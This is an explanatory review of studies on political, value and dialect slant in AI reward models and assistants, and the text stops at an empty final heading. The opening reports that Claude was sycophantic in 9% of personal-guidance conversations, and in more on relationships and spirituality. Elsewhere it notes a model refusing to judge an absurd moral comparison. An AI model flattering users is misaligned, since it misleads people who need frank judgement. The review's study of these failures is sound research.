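Anthropic, which aims to make Claude warm, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). A warm assistant can evidently avoid flattering people most of the time. Without a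 colder version of Claude for comparison, it is unclear whether warmth caused the failures or whether any assistant would be prone to sycophancy on subjects such as marriage and faith.

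## Political slant in reward models

A reward model that overrates warmth or agreement can distort answers for people of any politics. Reward models can also score one side's political opinions above the other's, whoever is asking. Earlier work had found that language models' answers to opinion surveys moved left during fine-tuning. But preference data reward helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it is hard to tell which one moves the answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues therefore tested reward models directly in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024).

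### Scoring statements from both sides

Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. One pair includes the left-leaning statement "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" and a right-leaning statement that employers should make the decision.

Three public reward models trained on human preferences then scored every statement. All three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap, relative to the spread of the scores, was wider in the larger models. The three models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason for the wider gap.

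The result depends on how well the pairs match. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement with the wrong political label. They also asked a small language model whether each statement was liberal or conservative. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements expressed a conservative idea in language more typical of the left, such as a defence of school choice based on parents' freedom and values.

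Some pairs also differ in tone. In the published sample, the left-leaning statement on clean energy is about the jobs it will create, while its counterpart is a complaint that subsidies waste money. On public transport, one statement is that it should be affordable and the other is that investment should be "minimized". A reward model that favors positive statements, as Arena's voters mildly do, would score the left-leaning side higher on such pairs even if it had no political preference. According to the paper, GPT-3.5 was instructed to keep the style and length of each pair similar, but the printed prompt contains no such instruction.

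### Reward models trained only on facts

In their second experiment, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models without human preferences. They trained three base models from the Pythia family, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, on pairs of true and false statements in which the true one was always labeled as preferred. One true statement was that the British Museum is in London, and one false statement was that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

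The pairs came from four datasets: FEVER (facts about people and things, from Wikipedia), SciQ (science questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and a set of simple facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The researchers trained models of three sizes on each dataset, repeating each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data. The left-leaning political statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left.

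The political examples found in the factual datasets can't explain the slant, because the researchers removed them before training the models. They searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset touched on politics, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change.

The slant could also come from style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both tend to contain words such as "not", a reward model could learn to give statements with those words lower scores. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the classifier leaned the same way as the reward models, so style may well explain the slant there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the reward models.

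This test is better at catching simple word patterns than subtle ones. Many of FEVER's false statements deny or restrict something, such as one that calls Usain Bolt "incapable of competing in sports". One untested possibility is that a large model learns from them to score denials lower in general, and so gives a lower score to the claim that universal basic income discourages work. The classifier would miss this connection because the two statements share almost no wording.

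The experiment by Fulay and colleagues also lacks a control, such as Pythia models trained on the same pairs with shuffled labels or on a preference unrelated to politics. If those models had leaned left too, rewarding truth would not be the cause. The researchers leave open whether training for truth produces more slant than training for other goals.

### Which topics lean which way

To compare topics, Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores:

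score = model effect + topic effect + (a + b) × R

R is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one, so a + b is how much higher right-leaning statements score than left-leaning ones on a given topic. The baseline gap, a, is the same for all topics, and b adjusts it for each topic. If a + b is negative, left-leaning statements score higher.

For the reward models trained on human preferences, a is −0.516. On taxation, b is +0.641, so a + b is +0.125 and right-leaning statements score slightly higher. The table gives a + b for six topics.

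| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Gun control | −0.715 | −0.045 |
| Labour unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Immigration | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |

The tax result is weaker than it looks, and the two sides may score about the same on taxes. The tax adjustment is statistically significant, so the left's advantage is clearly smaller on taxes than in the starting gap. But the total of 0.125 is smaller than the standard error of either number that goes into it (0.139 and 0.182), and the paper gives no standard error for the total.

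Most of the gaps in the first column are much larger, but this doesn't show how much human raters add, because the two groups of reward models were built on different language models and their scores may not be on the same scale.

### What this means for the claim that raters cause the slant

The second experiment found a political slant in reward models trained without ratings, which is evidence against the claim that raters are the only source of slant. Raters could still add a slant of their own. Separating the two sources would require training one copy of the same base model on facts, one on liberals' ratings and one on conservatives' ratings, then comparing how they score the same statements.

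The base model is a plausible source of political slant, since a reward model is a retrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 10 leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as the answer. One Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, and a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

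Across 54 such questions, the Llama-based models generally gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The differences were medium-sized.

To look for the origin, Christian and colleagues used the relationship behind direct preference optimisation to work backwards from two models' probabilities to the reward that would turn one model into the other. For a single word, that reward depends on ln(q / p), where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. This ratio can be huge for junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

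weighted score = ½ (p + q) × ln(q / p)

In a comparison of two finished assistants, one from each model family, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 entries and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. The base models also differed in how they ranked words about achievement and relationships. They had no preference training, so the difference between the families began before any rater was involved.

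Preference data can reduce the differences between reward models built on different language models. When Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data, the gap between them narrowed early in training but never closed with 77,000 preference pairs. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many didn't close the gap between reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and those built on Llama and Gemma.

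A preference for freedom over love isn't a political slant. The study also measured moral vocabulary. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so neither family is plainly to the left of the other. The study shows that values can pass from a base model into a reward model, but not that this caused the left-leaning scores.

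Pythia's training text makes that explanation more plausible. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from several training datasets and found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia. Perhaps the sources that state facts most reliably also lean left, so a model trained to reward factual statements learns to reward text that resembles those sources. The computer scientist Yoon Kim, who was not involved in the experiments, similarly suggests in MIT News' *Study* that language models learn entangled representations, so training for one task can bring out unintended biases.

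That remains a guess. Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found that the positions of most models they tested correlated strongly with those in the training data. The correlation was weaker for Pythia and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. The preference pairs used to train OLMo 3 were more lopsided than the Pile, Pythia's pretraining data, with 4.46 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Fine-tuning data could therefore strengthen a lean that began earlier.

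Other evidence points to fine-tuning as the main source of slant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven base models and their fine-tuned versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from near-even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China after fine-tuning. In six of the seven families, fine-tuning moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. This is national bias rather than left–right slant, but *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) likewise found base models near the political centre and their fine-tuned versions to the left of it.

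These findings may be compatible with a slant inherited from the base model. Bladon and Bent accept that a base model could have a bias that their multiple-choice questions don't detect. Training on true and false statements might then reveal that existing bias, much as fine-tuning on answers would. If so, replacing the raters would only partly help.

### Whether training for truth must produce a slant

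In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues for a stronger reading of these results, that an honest assistant has to lean left. On this view, an assistant trained for honesty will side with the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right. An assistant trained to be harmless will give more weight to avoiding harm and to fairness, which liberals stress, than to loyalty, authority and tradition. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the resulting lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

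The point about consensus is right but limited. An assistant shouldn't become vague about the causes of global warming to look neutral, and a test that penalised it for being correct would be a bad test of slant.

Hagendorff cites a study by Fulay and colleagues as evidence that truthfulness increases the slant, probably through subjects such as climate, but that study's results by topic don't fit this explanation well. The reward models trained on facts had no significant extra lean on climate change. In the regression, they leaned furthest left on labour unions, and they leaned right on the death penalty. Neither is a subject on which one side simply rejects an established scientific finding.

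Most of the published sample statements aren't factual claims. Whether the law should require paid family leave depends partly on its effects, but also on how much one values workers' security against employers' freedom. If a reward model prefers one answer after training on facts such as the location of the British Museum, that doesn't show that the answer is true. The argument about harmlessness doesn't apply to this experiment either, because the training pairs contained nothing about avoiding harm.

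Fulay and colleagues also never tested whether reducing the slant makes a reward model less accurate, as it would if truth and neutrality really conflicted. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *From Constitutions to Control*. They built a reward from separately scored criteria, then changed only how much liberal and conservative arguments counted. The trained models moved left or right accordingly, while their scores on a test of general knowledge stayed broadly stable. Such a test could miss some loss of accuracy on political subjects, but the result makes a necessary trade-off between accuracy and neutrality less likely.

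### Whose survey answers reward models match

Left and right are a coarse way to describe opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 survey questions. The reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and a formula turned the scores into percentages, with higher scores getting larger shares. Elle then measured how far these percentages were from each group's actual answers:

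match = average over all questions of (1 − distance ÷ largest possible distance)

On a scale where 1 would mean identical answers, the reward models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across models. On average, the models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

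This result is surprising next to the left-leaning scores, especially since UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant appear in both studies. The method may explain part of the difference. If a reward model barely distinguishes between four answers, the formula gives each about 25%, and the closest match will be whichever group is most evenly divided. People with strong ideologies tend to agree among themselves, so they would look badly represented. Elle's ranking may therefore partly reflect how weakly the reward models distinguish between answers, and it doesn't show that these models favour Southern opinions.

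Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding to the prompt a description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a question and answer that identified the group. The effects were small, and most reward models matched the intended group better without these additions. A developer probably can't fix a slanted reward model by specifying in the prompt whose views to represent. But most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond differently.

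### A slant against a way of speaking

Reward models can also favour the way one group speaks when the content is the same. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tests 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers translated the prompts and answers in existing preference pairs from mainstream American English, using rules checked by speakers of the dialect.

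On the translated pairs, the reward models gave the preferred answer the higher score 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in mainstream English, but scored the answer "1234" higher when the request was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

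All 17 reward models also gave lower scores to the translated texts than to the originals. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, they scored answers in mainstream English above answers in that dialect. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to answer in mainstream English whatever dialect the user writes in.

Some of this may be due to odd text. The rules also respell words to imitate pronunciation, and one translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model could penalize as a typing error. Results were mixed on pairs written by people, where the African American Language version scored higher on slightly more reward models than the mainstream version did. Those texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so this test is imperfect too.

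It also isn't obvious that an assistant should copy a user's dialect. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used that dialect than when it used standard English. The drop in accuracy is easier to condemn, since nobody wants worse judgements about safety or helpfulness because of how they write.

### From a statement's score to an assistant's answer

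People usually ask an assistant questions, such as whether paid family leave is a good idea, rather than send it a bare political statement to score. The assistant can answer by explaining both sides. Since training only makes answers the model already gives more or less likely, a gap between the reward scores of two one-sided statements matters little if the model almost never writes either.

The gap matters more when one-sided answers are common. Suppose a model takes each side equally often, and the reward model scores left-leaning answers 0.516 higher, the starting gap in the regression. At the pressure of 5 used in earlier examples, 93% of the one-sided answers would end up left-leaning. How many balanced answers remained would depend on the scores the reward model gave them, which Fulay and colleagues didn't measure.

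GPT-3.5 also wrote all of their statements. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models can favour the writing style of particular language models. Using the same model for both sides of a pair removes some of this problem, but some may remain if GPT-3.5 writes left-leaning statements in its natural voice and right-leaning ones as an imitation. Asking committed liberals and conservatives to write their own statements would help settle this.

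Gaebler and colleagues provide the best evidence that political slant in a reward model can carry over into an assistant's answers. They selected the candidate answer with the highest reward for each training question, then fine-tuned models to imitate the selected answers. All three models they trained shifted politically, even on topics left out of training.

Another experiment used preference labels for job recommendations that had been altered to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned this bias and passed it on to the assistants, which made more stereotyped recommendations for films as well as jobs.

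The researchers had introduced these biases on purpose, and each set of candidate answers varied enough for the reward to make a difference. The models also learned from fixed sets of answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant keeps writing new answers as it changes, which could weaken or amplify a slant in the reward.

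## Llama 3.1 before and after preference training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued political sentences in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing, while the assistant version described the subject or listed perspectives on it. Meta released both versions of this 8-billion-parameter model, so researchers can give them the same prompts. The result differs from what one would expect if reward models score left-leaning statements higher, as Fulay and colleagues found, since assistants trained with them should then lean left too.

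### A scale for partisan language

Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers to test whether they contain particular information, in this case which political party the text sounds like.

Tam had built the probe for an earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The assistant version of Llama read each tweet, and the probe learned to predict the author's party from the 4,096 activations at layer 18 of 32. It learned a weight for each activation, and together the weights define a direction, ω, that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Any text then gets a score:

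score = h · ω = h₁ω₁ + h₂ω₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆ω₄₀₉₆

Here h is the list of activations for the text. The probe's scores averaged 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic ones. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scores the Republican one higher about 94% of the time.

### What changed in the scores and the text

Tam gave both versions of Llama the openings of 84 sentences about political disputes, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak, then scored the activations at layer 18.

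| Score on the partisan direction | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range fell from 1.753 to about 0.4. The range depends on only two prompts, one about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and one about the ACLU, a civil liberties group. But the standard deviation, which uses all 84 prompts, also fell by more than two thirds.

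Preference training also changed the text. Given the words "Abortion access in America should be", the base model continued with "a right, not a privilege" and a complaint that most counties have no provider. The assistant described abortion access as "a complex and sensitive topic", gave a neutral summary and began to list the arguments. On some other prompts, the base model's text favored the conservative side. Such opinions are to be expected from a text predictor, since people who begin sentences like these usually have one. According to Tam, the assistant still distinguishes Republican from Democratic language internally but has learned not to express the distinction in ordinary answers.

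The text of the assistant's answers is better evidence of balance than their scores. The answers average 0.169, more than twice the average for Republican tweets, yet they don't read like Republican tweets. Tam traces part of this score to an activation feature that responds to formal writing with numbered points and citations. Republicans in the sample used that format more often, so the probe measures format as well as politics. Tam attributes a larger part, 0.114, to where congressional tweets generally fall on the scale, but that is hard to reconcile with both parties' tweets averaging less than 0.114.

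Formatting could also have narrowed the range. Developers usually add markers to an assistant's prompts to show where the user's turn begins and ends. If only the assistant's prompts had these markers, the markers could have made its activations more similar across subjects. Giving both versions identical input would rule this out.

Tam alone judged the answers to be neutral, and no panel of raters or AI graders scored them. A list of perspectives can still be slanted if it gives one side the better arguments. The published examples stop after a sentence or two. The one on federal diversity programmes, for instance, explains what they are "designed to promote" but ends without mentioning any criticism.

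### Which part of training changed the answers

Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores have no clear partisan meaning, because the probe learned its direction from the assistant. Measuring how partisan the base model's internal states are would require a second probe, trained on that model's activations. The study also covers only one small model from 2024, and larger models or those trained in other ways may behave differently.

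The comparison also does not isolate the effect of ratings. Meta put Llama 3.1 through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt and developers keep the best for further training. People's preferences can influence rejection sampling and DPO, but the assistant may have learned to list perspectives simply by imitating example answers.

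In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined these stages separately. They trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and, during training, asked them 550 open-ended questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the issue.

Supervised fine-tuning had a large effect, and the direction depended on the training examples. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The examples in Alpaca, a machine-written dataset, are mostly supportive of whatever position is under discussion. Training the same model on them barely changed the neutral share but raised support for immigration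 by 15 points.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of later preference training on standard datasets as minimal, which is fair for only some of their results. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, three training methods each reduced the share of neutral answers on abortion, immigration and climate change by 5 to 24 points. If Llama 3.1 followed the same pattern, its neutrality would have come from training on example answers, and preference training would have slightly reduced it.

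The small effect may be due to the preference pairs rather than the training method. In standard preference data, the chosen and rejected answers mostly differ in length, tone or writing style and seldom in their position on an issue. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite positions, DPO strongly increased support for immigration in a model that already leaned that way. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposing it.

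Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a similar resistance to change in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the base model on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in proportions they controlled. The trained models leaned further towards the majority side than the data did. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly mixed answers could remove the lean, but DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they had started. To undo a strong lean with DPO, the researchers needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. Balanced preference data may therefore preserve a lean introduced at an earlier stage.

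### Studies that find a move to the left

Several studies have found that fine-tuning moves models to the political left. An early one, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared models' answers to multiple-choice polling questions with those of different groups of Americans. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites it among the studies that found this leftward shift.

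Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, gave 12 political questionnaires to the same two versions of Llama that Tam studied. The assistant's answers were further left by an average of 11% of each scale's length. Most of that comes from one scale about sexism, where the difference was 95%, and without it the average is about 3%. The answers moved left on seven scales, right on four and not at all on one.

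On the sexism scale, the base model strongly agreed with every statement, including one that women seek power by controlling men, while the assistant disagreed with all of them. Fine-tuning may have made the model less sexist, or the base model may simply tend to agree with any statement.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) showed models a Swiss politician's answers to 60 questions from a questionnaire, then had them predict the politician's answer to another question. The examples help base models, which often fail to answer yes or no without them. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B predicted "yes" 65% of the time, while the assistant version did so 46% of the time.

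Fine-tuning changed most of the models' biases only slightly but reversed a few. Before fine-tuning, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models overestimated how many politicians would agree that a child does best with one parent at home full-time, but afterward they underestimated the number. The larger model's bias on free markets and redistribution hardly changed.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence of a leftward move on economics. They gave three questionnaires to the base and fine-tuned versions of two Llama 3 models. Because base models can ramble, they recorded whichever permitted answer had the highest probability. Both models moved left on economics on all three questionnaires. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, a popular online test, the larger model moved from −0.5 to −4.2, where −10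 is furthest left, but both models became less libertarian on the test's social scale.

Ceron and colleagues could follow one model, OLMo 3, through its training stages because its developers published the intermediate versions. Its political lean on policy issues had the same direction at every stage but was weaker in the base model. They caution that base models follow instructions poorly and answer inconsistently, which by itself makes a lean look weaker. Fine-tuning could therefore seem to create a political position when part of the change comes from the model learning to answer the question.

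### Whether the questionnaires create the slant

Tam suggests that the disagreement comes from the format of the questions. A model that has to agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more cannot reply that both sides have good arguments, and the test records its choice as a political lean. Tam's prompts were unfinished sentences, which let the assistant set out several views.

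In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave 10 assistants the 62 statements of the Political Compass without insisting that they choose one of its four answers, none of which is neutral. Several GPT models never chose one, and even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 answers that didn't fit the format, 95 disclaimed personal opinions and 63 argued both sides. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers can't infer much about a model from a side they had to force it to take.

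One of Neuman and colleagues' examples fits Tam's explanation well. The base model strongly agreed that the country needs "a mighty leader" to destroy "radical new ways", while the assistant neither agreed nor disagreed. This change is a move left on the scale, but it is also a move to neutrality.

A missing neutral option does not appear to be the whole problem. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked models for their stance on politicians' social media posts and let them answer "neutral" or "not sure". Fine-tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.1% to 16.2% in a Qwen model and from 3.1% to 22.1% in a Gemma model. The direction of these changes supports Tam, but even the fine-tuned models seldom answered "neutral". In the wider study, most models favoured posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans.

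Slant also appears when models answer in their own words. *Only a Little to the Left* measured the positions in models' free-text answers to survey questions and found fine-tuned models to the left of their base versions. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), models role-played people in political disputes, such as whether to unionise a workplace, and seven of the eight leaned left. The base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen scored almost the same, 25.7 and 26.1 on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), so fine-tuning doesn't seem to have caused that model's lean. Part of the measured lean may come from the AI graders, which gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of 15.5.

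These free-text tests still pressed models to take a position. *PoliticsBench* added deadlines to its scenarios and asked for "non-negotiables", and Osman and colleagues asked models for their own view. The result seems to depend on whether the prompt lets the model avoid taking a side, which a free-text question may not do. Tam's explanation is therefore plausible for prompts that only raise a subject, but it doesn't establish that answers are balanced whenever a model can write freely. Of the 100 answers that Röttger and colleagues examined, 22 argued for one side only.

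A proper test would put the same issues to base and fine-tuned versions of several models in four formats: a forced choice, a choice with an option to decline, an open question asking for the model's view, and an open question asking only about the subject. The option to decline should be an explicit "I choose not to answer", which would separate a refusal from a moderate opinion. A middle option can mean either moderate agreement or indecision, as *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) points out. Graders who didn't know which version wrote an answer would check its facts and compare the number and strength of the arguments for each side. Left-leaning and right-leaning people could separately judge how objective the answers seem.

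If Tam is right, fine-tuning should move models left mainly when they have to choose a side, and their open-ended answers should treat both sides equally well. If those answers consistently make better arguments for the left, the slant is real, and listing several perspectives makes it harder to see. Running the test after each stage of training, on a model such as OLMo 3, would also show whether example answers or preference pairs caused the shift.

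A political lean that appears only when a model is pressed to answer would still matter to someone who asks for a one-word answer on how to vote. But it may not carry over to other tasks. Across 26 models, Sakhawat and colleagues found that a model's positions on the questionnaires didn't significantly predict its mistakes in judging the political slant of news articles.

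## How Americans judged the political slant of 24 models

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked ordinary readers whether AI assistants' answers seemed slanted, which questionnaires and probes can't show. For their study, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements, 18 each, of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. The study measures perceived objectivity and doesn't check whether the answers were accurate.

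### From paired answers to a slant score

The questions covered disputes such as the death penalty, school vouchers, gun control and birthright citizenship. Most included both options. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one on whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay at its current level.

Respondents compared two answers to the same question without knowing which models had written them, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They picked the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of any bias, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers averaged these judgements to score each model, and a negative score meant a slant towards Democrats.

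Because readers could answer "neither", a score of zero can mean that they saw no slant. The Bradley–Terry votes behind reward models and Arena's ranking yield only differences between scores, so they could show that one model was to the left of another but not whether either was neutral.

An average slant score can hide how much readers disagreed about the same answers. If each judgement counts as −1 for a left slant, +1 for a right slant and 0 for none, a score of −0.17 could mean that readers found a left slant in 17% of judgements and a right slant in none, or that they found a left slant in 40% and a right slant in 23%.

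### What respondents saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The models still differed widely. Fox Business gives the results for one near each end of the range:

| | OpenAI's o3 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant score | −0.17 | −0.02 |
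| Topics with a perceived left slant | 27 | 6 |
| Topics with no perceived slant | 3 | 21 |
| Topics with a perceived right slant | 0 | 3 |

OpenAI's models, taken together, had the strongest perceived left slant of any company's, four times as strong as Google's. Elon Musk's xAI came second. Respondents didn't know whose answers they were reading, so they couldn't have been reacting to either company's reputation. The result for xAI is striking because some workers had complained that its instructions to tutors favoured the right. Those instructions evidently didn't make Grok's answers look right-wing, though it might have leaned further left without them.

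Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Harrison also reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. These results are hard to reconcile, because both parties must have seen a left slant in the models of at least one of those two companies. Independents' judgements may have pulled the average towards neutral.

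On the death penalty, respondents' judgments of objectivity followed the balance of the answers quite closely. An Alibaba model's answer supported abolition on the grounds that execution gives people no second chance, and it left out victims' families and deterrence. Respondents judged it left-leaning. They judged an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning, according to Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*. They found a Google model's answer neutral; it included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that the states remain divided.

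### Telling the models to be neutral

In a second experiment, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed the models to take a neutral stance and had respondents judge the new answers. These answers were more ambivalent and used words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides" more often. Respondents saw less slant, and the change was largest among Republicans. Respondents also trusted the new answers more and rated their quality higher. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

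The researchers changed the models' prompts without changing the models themselves. Their experiment shows that existing models can write answers that people find more neutral. It doesn't show that training on people's ratings would change perceived slant, because the researchers didn't train any model on the respondents' judgements.

Preference training could plausibly have a similar effect if raters choose the more neutral answers, and a later round of the survey offers fairly encouraging evidence that they do. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers scored as unslanted much higher in quality than answers slanted either way. Partisans rated answers slanted towards their own side higher than other people did, but they still rated the unslanted ones highest. A reward model trained on such ratings should give higher scores to answers that look unslanted, even if most of the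 raters belonged to one party.

Relying on this has two problems. People may call an answer unslanted because they like it, so the link between quality and neutrality could run in either direction. They can also mistake flattery for neutrality, and this study was poorly suited to detecting that because its questions contained no user opinion for a model to agree with. People who prefer balanced answers to a neutral question about guns may still prefer agreement once they have taken a side.

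The neutral answers may not have been much more balanced, either. The researchers attribute the lower perceived slant to ambivalent wording, which can appear in an answer with a fuller set of arguments or in a one-sided answer. Adding "this is a complex issue" to Alibaba's answer, without changing its arguments, would help show whether the wording alone makes an answer seem less slanted. If readers then found the answer neutral, a developer could reduce perceived slant without representing the other side any better.

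The researchers recommend that developers who still want to use feedback ask people specifically about slant. They told Fox Business that "like" buttons are a cruder signal because a like doesn't show whether slant affected the rating. Asking about slant would avoid some of the ambiguity in the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4o, but a reward model trained on the answers would still learn what looks neutral to the people asked.

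Surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly, and AI graders aren't yet a good substitute. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. Hall raises the same objection to Anthropic's and OpenAI's published measurements of political bias, which use AI graders. He suggested to Harrison that companies periodically survey small groups of users and train models on their responses. A grader trained this way would resemble a reward model trained on a narrower question, and it would need new human judgements as people's sense of what is neutral changed.

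### Whether partisans see bias in fair answers

Partisans often think that fair coverage is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In a well-known 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side. Republicans might likewise see a left slant in an answer that treats both parties fairly.

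The effect can explain why Republicans saw more slant than Democrats, but it doesn't easily explain why Democrats also saw a left slant. If the effect shifted every partisan's judgement by 0.06 toward seeing bias against their own party, a neutral answer would score −0.06 among Republicans and +0.06 among Democrats. An answer that would otherwise score −0.10 would score −0.16 among Republicans and −0.04 among Democrats. The survey's results look like the second case. Especially sensitive Republicans could move the overall average to the left, but they couldn't change the sign of the Democrats' score, so the Democrats' judgements are the most persuasive part of the study.

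Westwood, Grimmer and Hall make a similar argument. They add that their topics mostly concern trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, so they doubt that respondents were mistaking factual information for political slant.

This reply works well for the death penalty, where people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about punishment. It is less convincing for tariffs, which were also among the topics. Whether to protect an industry at consumers' expense is a question of values, but a tariff's effect on prices is largely a question of fact. An answer that accurately reports the costs might strike both Democrats and Republicans as left-leaning because they know which party currently favours tariffs. Agreement between the parties shows that the perceived slant isn't only a matter of partisan offence, but it could still reflect an assumption that both parties share.

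Hall accepts that users may see an inaccurate answer as neutral or an accurate one as slanted. He and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear, and he thinks people might perceive even a just-the-facts tone as biased. A model can also be too neutral. *AI's Political Architecture* recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk tweeting memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the decision to each individual. A rule that rewarded only low perceived slant could encourage more answers like that, at least until readers recognized them as absurd.

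### Newer models and different instructions

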